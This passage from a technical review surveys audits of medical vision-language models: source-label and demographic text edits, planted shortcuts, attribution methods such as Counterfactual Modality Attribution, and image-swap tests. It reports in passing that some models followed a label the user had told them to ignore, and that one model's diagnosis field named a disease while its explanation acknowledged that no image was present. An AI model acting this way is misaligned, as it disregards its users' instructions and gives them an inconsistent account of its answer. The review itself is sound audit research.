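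A clean-looking image should barely lower this estimate, because real images have no feature that proves they are real and a good edit leaves few traces. InternVL-3.5-14B catches only 9.6% of the fake skin images. Even if it never raised a false alarm, finding nothing suspicious would reduce the probability only from 83% to 82%. In the benchmark, by contrast, the label appears on every image in its condition, real or fake, so it is not evidence of either, but the prompt does not include this information.

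Chiu and colleagues argue that if a model calls the same X-ray real with one record and fake with another, anyone who controls the record can change the verdict. A forger can enter "Hospital" as the source to help a fake pass as real, and a clerical error can send a genuine claim for investigation. They want a model whose judgement of authenticity stays stable when the record changes. They also reject screening the images first with an image-only detector as a solution, because such detectors make mistakes and many workflows still need a decision based on both image and record. The ambiguous label "AI-preprocessed" supports their concern, because it moved some verdicts towards "fake" even though it doesn't imply that an image is fake.

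This is a good argument for securing the source field, but it doesn't show that the models gave the label too much weight. Whether they did depends on how reliable the label is, and the experiment didn't tell the models that. The 61.1-point fall measures the effect of a false label, so the harm in practice would depend on how often real records contain one.

The objection does not undermine the finding that one field can change the verdict, because nothing else in the input changed. It also does not undermine the finding that the models' better detection of fakes came from the label, which matters to anyone who uses such a score as evidence of visual skill. The models' failure to ignore the field on request also stands, and it is the hardest result to defend as sensible weighing of evidence, because the field's value as evidence is no longer a reason to follow it once the user has said it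 should not count. For MedGemma-27B on the NIH X-rays, the affected cases include every real image it had accepted at baseline, so selecting them can hardly have exaggerated the failure.

Newer models also follow sources that the user has told them to ignore, though less often. *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) showed three small commercial models pictures of worksheets with a student's answer and a conflicting one, and told them to ignore both. The questions involved trade-offs with no single right answer. The models chose the conflicting answer 5.4% of the time when the heading above it read "Alternative answer", and 24.9% of the time when only the heading was changed, to an official answer key. This was an increase of 19.5 points (95% interval 13.6 to 25.7). GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in 8.9% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 34.8%.

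A direct way to answer the objection is to tell the model that the label is uninformative. *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with text-only survey data. Five language models predicted a person's answers from ten of that person's other answers, sometimes with a country label that the researchers had picked at random from six countries. The researchers left the choice of country unexplained in one prompt and told the model in another that it was random and unrelated to the person. Under both prompts, the predictions moved towards the named country's typical answers by 0.214, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between that country and the six-country average. The disclosure reduced the shift by 0.0003 (95% interval −0.0157 to 0.0166).

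The true country improved the predictions, so using the field made sense when it was genuine. The models used it just as much when told it was random, although in the main test the random country did not clearly make their predictions worse. In the medical audit, telling the model that the source label is random would show whether it follows the label only when the label might be true.

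## Changing only the patient's age, sex or race

Age, sex and race describe the patient, unlike a source label, which describes the image. Changing one of them can take a single word, but the result is harder to interpret than the result of changing a source label, because age and sex affect how likely many diseases are. Most researchers who make these edits want to know whether a model treats groups of patients differently, not whether it uses the image.

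### Building the pairs

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gives detailed rules for constructing the edits, although its test uses only text. Five language models read short summaries of emergency department visits and assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). For 9,346 summaries, Young and Matthews wrote a second version with the opposite gender and a new first name, but the same age, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The hospital records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added invented ones. They chose each replacement from names common in the patient's own racial group, because a name from another group might also suggest a change of race.

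Some records no longer make sense when the patient's sex is changed. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases from the start and left another 22 summaries unpaired because the complaint concerned, for example, a pregnancy or the prostate. A filter on complaints can still miss contradictions elsewhere in the record, such as a contraceptive pill in the medication list of a patient changed from female to male.

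Other studies also exclude pairs that are possible but might change the right answer. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) excludes 44 of 330 cases because the disease is much more common in one sex. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes a case if the descriptor is necessary for the answer, if changing it could alter the standard of care, or if it is tied to something like an infection risk or a workplace hazard.

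Changing the name and gender together doesn't show which one matters, so Young and Matthews also tested them separately on two models. The ratio in the table is the number of flips that made the female version less urgent divided by the number that made the male version less urgent.

| Edit | Gemini 3 Flash, flips | Ratio | DeepSeek-V3.1, flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
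| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5% | – | 9.9% | – |

The name-only swap works as a control edit. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it flipped nearly as many answers as the gender swap, so the net flip rate for gender is only about one percentage point. The evidence that gender matters comes from the direction of the flips, which lowered the assigned urgency much more often for women than for men.

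Oddly, Gemini 3 Flash flipped more often under either change alone than under both together. The likely explanation is that Young and Matthews ran the separate swaps through a different cloud provider. They ran only the edited versions there, so they must have compared these with answers from the original provider, and switching providers may have caused many of the flips.

### Flips between identical texts

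In another condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both twins' texts and changed the remaining pronouns to "they". The twins had differed only in name and gender, so the texts should now have been identical. Any remaining flips should be ordinary variation between runs.

| Model | Flips, name and gender swapped | Flips, details removed from both | Ratio, name and gender swapped |
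|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

A direct rerun of Gemini 3 Flash on unchanged summaries supports this interpretation, because it changed only 2 of 499 answers (0.4%). Young and Matthews did no such rerun for the other four models. They conclude that all five are systematically sensitive to gender, and that removing the details helps some models and makes others worse. But for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, identical texts produced about as many flips as the gender swap, or more. Instability could explain most of their flips. (The comparison isn't exact, since a summary without an age may be harder to classify and so produce less stable answers.)

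DeepSeek's ratio is still good evidence of a gender effect. Random flips should divide evenly, and they did when the details were removed and the ratio fell to 1.00. With the details present, when the model's answer flipped on chest pain, it rated the female version as less urgent 91 times and the male version 10 times.

### Studies that keep the image fixed

An early study, *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tried demographic text as a way to reduce bias in CheXzero, a model that scores how well a chest film matches a sentence. CheXzero wrongly labelled female, younger and Black patients as healthy more often than others. Adding the patient's details to the prompt, as in "Does this female patient have Pneumonia?", shrank the gaps between groups for lung opacity and for "No Finding", but not for pneumonia.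 This wasn't a counterfactual edit, because the details were meant to give the model useful information, not to mislead it.

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that used 705 panoramic dental radiographs and kept each image fixed. Each radiograph appeared with twelve versions of the text. Ten gave different combinations of race and sex, one set both fields to "Not stated", and one omitted the fields. The rest of the text stayed the same and described a 42-year-old with three weeks of discomfort in the back teeth. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 25,380 assessments in all.

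The labels had small but systematic effects. On a five-step scale of how invasive the treatment should be, GPT-5.4 scored Hispanic patients 0.052 of a step higher, and Gemini scored Black patients 0.026 higher. If every change were a single step, 0.052 would mean a net increase for about one radiograph in twenty. Claude's scores for invasiveness, prognosis and confidence also varied with race. No shift on any scale reached 0.06 of a step. Individual changes may have cancelled out, but the net effects were far smaller than the collapse that a swapped report or an AI-edited label caused.

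Adding empty fields marked "Not stated" changed some models' output, so even that label was not fully neutral. Saravi and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than clinical bias, because they didn't measure whether the recommendations were right. The three models agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more often than chance, so the choice of model mattered more than any label.

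Horiuchi and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, each in eight versions that combined four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. The models received the patient's history with either the images or a written description of them. With images, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 48.3% and 51.4% across every version and prompt.

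The study reports ten significant differences between racial groups and four between the sexes, and concludes that the models are biased. But it made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 11 significant results by race and 4 by sex. The study therefore gives little evidence of a difference in accuracy, though the diagnoses themselves may have changed.

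In *MedQA-MM*, Wang and colleagues removed or neutralised a social or demographic detail, such as race, occupation, housing or insurance, in 302 image questions instead of replacing it with another. They ran each version ten times on 17 model configurations. Average accuracy changed by between −1.29 and +0.26 percentage points, depending on the model family. They also used GPT-5.4 to judge whether an explanation relied on the detail. Of the 372 responses judged to rely on race, ethnicity or origin, 69 (18.5%) went from right to wrong without it. Some of these would have gone wrong on a rerun even with the detail left in.

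The paper also gives three examples from GPT-5.4-mini. In the first, the only one with an image, the model correctly identified a rare lung tumour in a 52-year-old woman. When the text added that she "self-identifies as Black", it chose sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and cited her race as a reason. In the other two, adding that a patient was uninsured led the model to diagnose tuberculosis, and adding that a patient needed a Spanish interpreter led it to diagnose amoebic liver abscess. Wang and colleagues chose these cases because the effect was strong, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

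### What the models answer without an image

*MedQA-MM* also tests how well models answer from text alone. Across six medical image benchmarks, 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. Wang and colleagues then selected and repaired 1,000 questions to make them harder to answer without the image. On this subset, the models scored 26.59% with the full input, 5.21% without the image and 12.33% with only the options.

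The 5.21% score is well below the 20% or so expected from guessing on a five-option question, so uninformative text alone doesn't explain it. Wang and colleagues selected questions partly for their dependence on the image, which favours questions that models get wrong without it. Refusals to answer also lower the score. The full-input score is so close to guessing that a demographic edit on this subset would have few reliably correct answers to change.

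*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) removes the image and nearly all the clinical text. The prompt falsely states that an image is attached, gives the patient's age, sex and race, and asks for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a skin mole. Vohra ran each of 12 patient descriptions, and a prompt with no description, 100 times on three models. The table shows GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for some of these prompts.

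| Patient described | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | Pneumonia, 7% | Meningioma, 1% | Benign mole, 16% |
| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax, 54% | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Benign mole, 47% |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Neurosarcoidosis, 34% | Benign mole, 43% |
| White man, 65 | Chronic obstructive lung disease, 41% | Glioma, 63% | Melanoma, 40% |
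| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Meningioma, 61% | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 47% |

Vohra measured how far each description shifted the answers, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of answers) to 1 (no overlap). The shift was 0.59 for the 32-year-old Black man's chest X-ray, while paraphrasing the prompt shifted the answers by at most 0.04.

The other two models usually declined to name a disease, with Gemini 3.1 Pro declining almost every time. Claude Opus 4.7 never named one for a mole without a description, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94% of runs for the 65-year-old white man. Replacing "skin mole" with "skin lesion" made Claude decline every time but hardly affected GPT-5.4. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the explanation mentioned the missing image, but the diagnosis field still contained a disease. An audit that searched only the explanations would have counted those responses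 as refusals.

These results could help calculate directional agreement for demographic edits. A rewritten indication implies one chosen diagnosis, but "Black" or "65-year-old" doesn't, so there is no obvious answer to compare the model's with. Running the edited text without the image would show which diagnosis the model associates with it. GPT-5.4 often associated young Black patients with sarcoidosis, the same diagnosis that GPT-5.4-mini switched to in the printed example. But GPT-5.4 also answered sarcoidosis in 53% of its runs for young white women, so race isn't the only source of that answer.

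### When the answer should change

A patient's age and sex are evidence about the diagnosis. A spot on the lung is more likely to be cancer at 75 than at 25, so a model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong.

Vohra points out that the Hearsay results could come from biased training data or from real differences in prevalence, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. The experiment can't separate the two. But prevalence can justify only the direction of the shift, not its size. Most moles on 65-year-old white men are benign, and sarcoidosis is uncommon in every group, so neither diagnosis should dominate when there is no image.

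An edited descriptor may also contradict the image. A ten-year-old's wrist film shows growth plates, the bands of cartilage where bones lengthen, so changing the recorded age to 70 contradicts the film because a 70-year-old no longer has them. Changing the recorded race can similarly contradict a photograph of skin. If the model's answer then changes, it may be responding to the contradiction rather than failing to use the image.

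An edited label can conflict with the image in ways people can't see. Using CheXzero's internal representation of chest films, Yang and colleagues could identify female patients with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists identified race only slightly better than chance. A radiologist may therefore approve an edited label that conflicts with information the model can extract from the film. For age, auditors can reduce the problem by making smaller changes, such as from 50 to 58, but these are also less likely to change the model's answer.

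### Unfair treatment and neglect of the image

Young and Matthews base their test on counterfactual fairness, a definition from Kusner and colleagues. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let $A$ be the group, $X$ the other recorded facts and $\hat{Y}$ the decision. For a person with $A = a$ and $X = x$, the definition requires

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

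for every decision $y$ and every other group $a'$. The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ means setting the group to $a'$ in a causal model and letting everything that depends on it change too. A patient of the other sex would have a different chest film, with a different breast outline and often a different heart size. Keeping the film and changing the word therefore tests something narrower, which is whether the written descriptor itself affects the decision.

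Comparisons between whole groups can miss such an effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest bias against female versions, yet at each urgency level it assigned, the share of cases that ended in hospital admission differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between female and male patients.

A test for neglect of the image checks whether the model dropped a finding that it could detect in the image. The two tests can give different results for the same response.

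| Result of the edit | Unfair treatment? | Neglect of the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Race changes, the diagnosis stays correct, and the treatment becomes less urgent | Yes | No |
| Race changes, and a correct diagnosis that is plain on the film becomes wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Age changes from 30 to 75, and a correct diagnosis that is plain on the film becomes wrong | Not necessarily, because age can be a good reason to decide differently | Yes |
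| Race changes, and the model repeats a diagnosis it took entirely from the history | No | Yes, but the edit can't detect it |

A stable answer doesn't prove that the model used the image, whether the edit rewords the question or changes the patient's demographics. The small effects of race and sex on the dental recommendations therefore don't show that those models relied on the radiographs. The models could have based much of their advice on the description of the 42-year-old's back teeth, which was the same in every version.

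The two tests also need different cases. *EQUITRIAGE* counts every pair of twins because any difference between their answers is relevant to fairness, including a change from one wrong answer to another. A rate calculated this way is not comparable with a harmful flip rate, even for the same model and images.

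## Testing the audit on models with a known shortcut

For most of the models in these audits, nobody knows what the answers depend on, so it is hard to tell whether an audit's conclusion is correct. To check, researchers can train a model to use a planted shortcut, then test whether the audit finds it.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out an early protocol for text. They took film reviews and online comments and added examples in which invented tokens determined the label, regardless of the rest of the text. To check that the trained model used the tokens, they tested it on a set where only the tokens predicted the label. It had to score close to 100%, and a model trained on the original data had to do no better than chance. The first scored at least 99.7% and the second 50%. They then tried several salience methods,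 which highlight the words that matter most to a model's answer. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple shortcuts.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag in hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty. They measured a model's reliance on the tag with a spurious score. For a model $f$, a planted cue $c$ and the class $j$ that the cue signals, the score is

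$$\text{SC} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

The researchers added the cue to images that the model had put in another class and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They classified a model as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

This score is the result of a counterfactual edit. If an auditor suspects a cue, editing it in is about as direct a test as there is. Cues that nobody has thought of are harder to find. The explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested could pick out a visible tag when the user knew to look for it, but not reliably otherwise. In a study with 200 participants, none of the methods helped people who had not been told about the possible cues. A text-edit audit has a similar limitation, because it tests only the words that somebody chose to edit.

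### How Counterfactual Modality Attribution works

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid having to guess the cue. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), searches for edits that change a classifier's prediction, then works out how much of the change comes from the image and how much from the text. CMA needs the classifier's scores for each class but not its weights.

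1. Two diffusion models, which learn to rebuild data from a corrupted version, propose the edits. The image model adds noise to all or part of the picture and reconstructs it. The text model blanks out lines of a record or sentences of a report, then fills the gaps with lines from the training data or leaves them empty.
2. The classifier scores the candidates, and the search favours those that make the original prediction less likely. It chooses a text edit with the original image in place, then edits the image with that new text fixed.
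3. The search accepts an edited pair if the predicted class changes and stays changed when the image model reconstructs the edited image several times. It keeps a few accepted pairs, preferring those close to the original.
4. The classifier scores four combinations: both originals, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and both edits.

The score $v$ is the log-odds of the class that the model originally predicted, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Let $v_{IT}$ be the score with both originals, $v_I$ with only the image original, $v_T$ with only the text original, and $v_0$ with neither. The image, text and interaction terms are

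$$A_{\text{image}} = v_I - v_0, \qquad A_{\text{text}} = v_T - v_0$$

$$A_{\text{interaction}} = (v_{IT} - v_0) - (A_{\text{image}} + A_{\text{text}})$$

Here is an invented example.

| Image | Text | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.0 | 95% |
| Original | Edited | 0.5 | 62% |
| Edited | Original | 2.2 | 90% |
| Edited | Edited | −1.0 | 27% |

The image term is $0.5 - (-1.0) = 1.5$ and the text term is $2.2 - (-1.0) = 3.2$. The total change is $3.0 - (-1.0) = 4.0$, so the interaction is $4.0 - (1.5 + 3.2) = -0.7$. The text contributes about twice as much as the image. The negative interaction means the image and text partly duplicate each other, so restoring both adds less than the sum of restoring each alone.

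An ordinary text-edit audit would use only the first two rows. It would measure a text effect of $3.0 - 0.5 = 2.5$, which is the text term plus the interaction. If there were only two classes, it would record no flip, because the original answer would still have a probability of 62%.

The terms depend heavily on what the search edits. If it changes the prediction by editing only the text, the image is the same in all four combinations, so the image and interaction terms are exactly zero, even if a different image would also have changed the answer. The search also steers text edits more directly than image edits, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect which edits it finds. InterSHAP, a related method, avoids the search. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), it replaces a missing input with the average internal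 representation across the dataset. This removes each patient's information from that input, but the average may not correspond to anything a real patient would produce.

### Whether it finds the planted cues

Hasić and colleagues first tested whether CMA could identify which input a classifier used. They built a synthetic task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by pairing each coloured digit with a text record containing a different number. One classifier learned to output the digit in the image, and another the number in the text. CMA identified the right input in all 100 cases tested for each classifier.

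Some older methods did not reliably identify which input the classifier used. Input×Gradient, which uses the classifier's internal gradients, correctly chose the image in 94.3% of cases for the image classifier, but chose the text in only 12.0% for the text classifier. It would have seemed to work well if tested only on the image classifier. A method for detecting reliance on text therefore needs to be tested on a model that relies on text.

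The next tests used planted shortcuts. In the MNIST data, 2% of inputs had a small marker in the corner of the image that indicated the digit 0, and 2% had a line beginning "Site:" that revealed the class. For a clinical test, Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier to sort 2,182 studies from OpenI, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports, into normal and abnormal. In 6% of them, about 130 studies, a hospital mark burned into the image indicated "abnormal". The classifiers learned to follow the corner marker 83% of the time, the "Site:" line 77% and the hospital mark 97%.

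CMA flags a prediction when its three terms are unusual compared with those of a reference set. The AUROC, which is the probability that a prediction driven by a shortcut looks more unusual than one without a shortcut, was 0.987 on the MNIST data and 1.000 on OpenI. The table gives the average share of the attribution that went to each input, ignoring sign, and the rest is interaction. It also gives the share of cases flagged at two thresholds.

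| Data and planted cue | Image | Text | Flagged at 0.10 | Flagged at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 39.6% | 41.2% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| MNIST, corner marker | 74.9% | 15.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, "Site:" line | 8.0% | 72.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenI, none | 18.8% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| OpenI, hospital mark | 77.7% | 15.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The text shortcut was the hardest to detect, and the audit missed more than a quarter of cases at the stricter threshold. The only shortcut tested on clinical data was a mark in the image, so the perfect score on OpenI does not show that the audit can detect text shortcuts in clinical data. Those may also be harder to detect, because the classifier already relied mostly on the text in ordinary OpenI cases. The hospital mark stood out because it made the classifier rely mostly on the image, whereas a shortcut in the report would increase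 its existing reliance on the text.

The samples were very small, with at most 15 inputs in each MNIST group and at most 10 in each OpenI group. The percentages for the "Site:" line are consistent with 14 inputs, each explained three times, with 31 of the 42 explanations flagged. There were no false alarms among 10 clean films, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

InterSHAP almost matched CMA, with an AUROC of 0.985 against CMA's 1.000, so there is no reason in these data to prefer CMA for detection alone. CMA's clearer advantage is that it also shows which edit changed the prediction, while InterSHAP gives no location. Hasić and colleagues measured the overlap between the edited region and the planted cue on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.97 for the corner marker, 0.84 for the hospital mark and 1.00 for the "Site:" line. A reviewer who can see the edit can judge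 whether the model used a shortcut or real evidence, which isn't possible from the three terms alone.

Hasić and colleagues also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, using 47 dermatology cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The text's share of the attribution rose from 29.8% for the shortest texts to 52.7% for the longest, while the image's share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. This agrees with Buckley and colleagues' finding that text matters more as it gets longer. But it only weakly confirms the method, because nobody knows how much this model truly relies on the text, and a longer text gives the search more to edit.

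### Shortcuts that most cases share

CMA is designed to find unusual predictions, so it can miss a shortcut that the model uses most of the time. It measures how unusual a prediction is by the distance between the prediction's three terms and those of the 25th nearest reference case. Four of the 100 OpenI reference cases had the hospital mark, so a new case with the mark had at most four similar neighbours, and its 25th nearest was an unmarked case some distance away. If 60 had carried the mark, the 25th nearest would probably have been a marked case close by, and the prediction would have looked typical.

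Using more neighbours wouldn't solve this. If the audited cases resemble the reference set, CMA flags roughly the most unusual tenth of them at a threshold of 0.10. If 60% of cases rely on the same shortcut, it can flag only about a sixth of those, even if it never flags a clean case.

Cues this common do occur. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that one component of an image model attended to the annotation text printed on the film in 62% of clinical chest X-rays. It is less clear whether the annotations affected the model's answers, because disabling the three components that attended to them had no significant effect on the output ($p = 0.532$). The paper attributes this to the signal having spread too widely through the model, but the result would look the same if the annotations had no effect on the answers.

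*UNMASK* (2026) describes a check for text classifiers that can work even when the shortcut appears in most cases. Suppose a phrase usually accompanies a particular label. The check measures how often the model predicts that label in cases that contain the phrase but have a different label, and compares this with the rate when the phrase is absent. It needs enough cases that lack the phrase or pair it with a different label. Texts with and without the phrase may differ in other ways, so *UNMASK* uses the check only as a screen before generating counterfactual edits.

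Another option is to vary how often the planted cue appears. *Hide and Seek* (2026) did this for image classifiers, with shortcut rates of up to 100%. As a classifier relied more on the shortcut, its accuracy without the shortcut fell, and a good method should have given less weight to the real content of the image. The paper's own method did so on both datasets (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82), but a competing method gave the real content more weight on one of them (−0.84). Repeating the OpenI test with the hospital mark in 6%, 30% and 60% of studies would show at what rate CMA stops finding it.

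### How joint training can produce a text shortcut

A model can learn a text shortcut without anyone planting it. In *UniMod*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same VLM to detect glaucoma from retinal photographs, from clinical notes and from both. They did the same for pleural effusion with chest X-rays and radiology reports. To reduce label leakage, they removed diagnoses, drug names and procedures from the eye notes, and they removed any sentence mentioning an effusion or pleural fluid from the radiology reports. The table shows the AUROCs, including those for UniMod, their proposed training method.

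| Training | Glaucoma | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.734 | 0.909 |
| Text only | 0.814 | 0.961 |
| Both, standard training | 0.716 | 0.908 |
| Both, UniMod | 0.850 | 0.966 |

Under standard training, the model with both inputs did worse than the model with text alone. Gu and colleagues attribute this to standard training correcting only the combined answer. If the text is enough to get the training cases right, the error shrinks and the model then learns little from the image. At the end of training on the glaucoma data, the loss (a measure of error) was 0.026 for the combined answer but 0.774 for an answer from the image alone, which is worse than the loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ from always giving a probability of 50%. Removing the image at test time lowered the AUROC only from 0.716 to 0.703, while removing the text lowered it to 0.627.

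The multimodal model's very low training loss and poor test score suggest that it had memorised training cases as well as relying on the text. If it had only used the notes, it should have matched the text-only model's 0.814.

For the chest X-rays, Gu and colleagues measure the shortcut as the gap between the standard model's AUROC from text (0.91) and from the image (0.33). But a model that had learned nothing from the image would score about 0.5, and reversing the image scores would give 0.67, so the image output contains some information. The gap of 0.58 therefore overstates how much of the image the model failed to learn. Standard training corrects only the combined answer, so the model may never have learned to turn its image representation into an answer.

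UniMod trains the model to answer from the image alone, the text alone and both, and penalises errors in all three. It also encourages similar internal representations for a patient's image and text, and for patients with the same diagnosis. On the glaucoma data, UniMod scored 0.736 without the text, about the same as the model trained only on images, and 0.813 without the image. Adding the image to the text raised the score by 0.037. For pleural effusion, UniMod beat the text-only model by only 0.005. The reports probably still contained much of the answer, as Shahid and Iqbal's reports did after they deleted the names of the findings.

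Gu and colleagues point out that removing an input shows which input a model depends on, but not which cue within that input. Their two jointly trained models would be a useful test for a text-edit audit. The standard model should follow a misleading note more often than UniMod does, and an audit that found no difference would be suspect. The original eye notes could also supply cases for UNMASK's comparison, because 15.2% of them contain a statement such as "has glaucoma" even though the patient's label is negative.

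### Checking the edit itself

An audit can also go wrong if the edit changes more than the intended cue. When an edit adds text, the extra length alone may affect the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* by asking MedGemma-4B to choose a skin disease from a list. They added a description of each disease's typical appearance to the list. One control replaced the descriptions with the same amount of generic dermatology text, and another paired the descriptions with the wrong diseases. The table shows accuracy on two collections of skin images.

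| Text in the list of options | Fitzpatrick17k | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease names only | 16.73% | 46.22% |
| Names with the right descriptions | 24.01% | 52.23% |
| Names with generic text of the same length | 16.68% | 36.36% |
| Names with shuffled descriptions | 12.71% | 15.64% |

On PAD-UFES-20, generic text lowered accuracy by 9.9 points, although it contained nothing that distinguished one disease from another. Shuffled descriptions lowered it by 30.6 points, and about a third of that loss was due to added text. Comparing them only with the bare names would have made the whole loss look like an effect of the wrong content. On Fitzpatrick17k, generic text made almost no difference to accuracy, so an auditor can't assume that the effect of length in one dataset will hold in another.

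Accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k stayed steady, but some answers could still have changed from right to wrong while a similar number changed from wrong to right. The results with shuffled descriptions are also hard to interpret. If the photograph shows psoriasis and the description of psoriasis is attached to the name "vitiligo", a model that matches the image to the description will answer "vitiligo", which counts as an error. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from models using the image well.

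When an audit rewrites existing text, a paraphrase is a closer control than generic text. In Bhowal and colleagues' experiments, changing one clinical detail in a model's explanation flipped 36.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 55.9% of MedGemma's, compared with their answers when given the image and the original explanation. Subtracting the paraphrase flip rates given earlier leaves 34.6 and 53.1 percentage points. The original and edited explanations shared on average 76% of their distinct words for LLaVA-Med and 86% for MedGemma, so the amount of rewording is unlikely to explain the difference.

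However, the prompt in this comparison told the models to base their answer only on the supplied text. Without that instruction, the flip rate for the edited explanations fell by 9.0 points for MedGemma but barely changed for LLaVA-Med. The instruction also makes it harder to interpret a test in which Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey rectangle, because it had already told the models to disregard the image. The replacement raised the flip rates by only 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 points for MedGemma.

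A paraphrase works as a control only if it preserves the meaning. When Sadanandan and Behzadan had a second model check GPT-4's rewordings of chest X-ray questions, the second model rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. The effect of a valid paraphrase also varies so much between models that each model needs its own control.

The audit's result depends just as much on the choice of edit. When Bhowal and colleagues changed whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edited text 42.4% of the time and MedGemma 71.9%. When they switched the finding's side between left and right, the rates were 3.4% and 26.3%, though these come from only 29 and 38 cases. Someone who edited only the side would have concluded that LLaVA-Med hardly used the text.

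## Keeping the text and changing the image

A model that answers "Yes" to every question ignores the image, but it gets a perfect score in a text-edit audit because no edit changes its answer, so its harmful flip rate is zero. To catch this, researchers also keep the text fixed and change the image. The two tests together have four possible results.

| | The answer changes with the image | The answer stays the same when the image changes |
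|---|---|---|
| The answer changes with the text | The model uses both, or it is unstable | The model follows the text |
| The answer stays the same when the text changes | The model follows the image | The model gives a fixed answer, or the edits were too weak to move it |

Counterfactual Modality Attribution measures the same two effects within a single case by testing four combinations of original and edited inputs. A changed answer does not by itself show that a model uses the image, because an unstable model also changes its answers. The new answer should also be correct for the new image more often than chance.

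### Films with the same or the opposite label

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest radiographs. The systems were five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a classifier that received only the radiograph. None received clinical text, and most questions took the form "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?"

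For the 1,852 questions of this kind, they replaced the film with one from another patient who had the same label for the finding, and then with one from a patient who had the opposite label. Two rates describe what happened to the answers that were right on the original film. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stayed the same under the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that changed under the opposite-label swap. The swap specificity premium (SSP) is the difference between the two rates of change:

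$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (1 - \text{UAR})$$

The same-label swap works like a control edit, since it shows how often any new film changes the answer.

| System | UAR | OFR | SSP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-only classifier | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
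| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" every time. It may vary its answers more with longer text, because Bhowal and colleagues flipped more than a third of LLaVA-Med's answers by editing explanations. Lotfinia and colleagues also ran a converted copy of the model without checking it against the original. They classed Mistral as unstable because it changed its answers about as often whether or not the label changed. The other four systems count as using the image, and each of the eight stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions about films from a second hospital.

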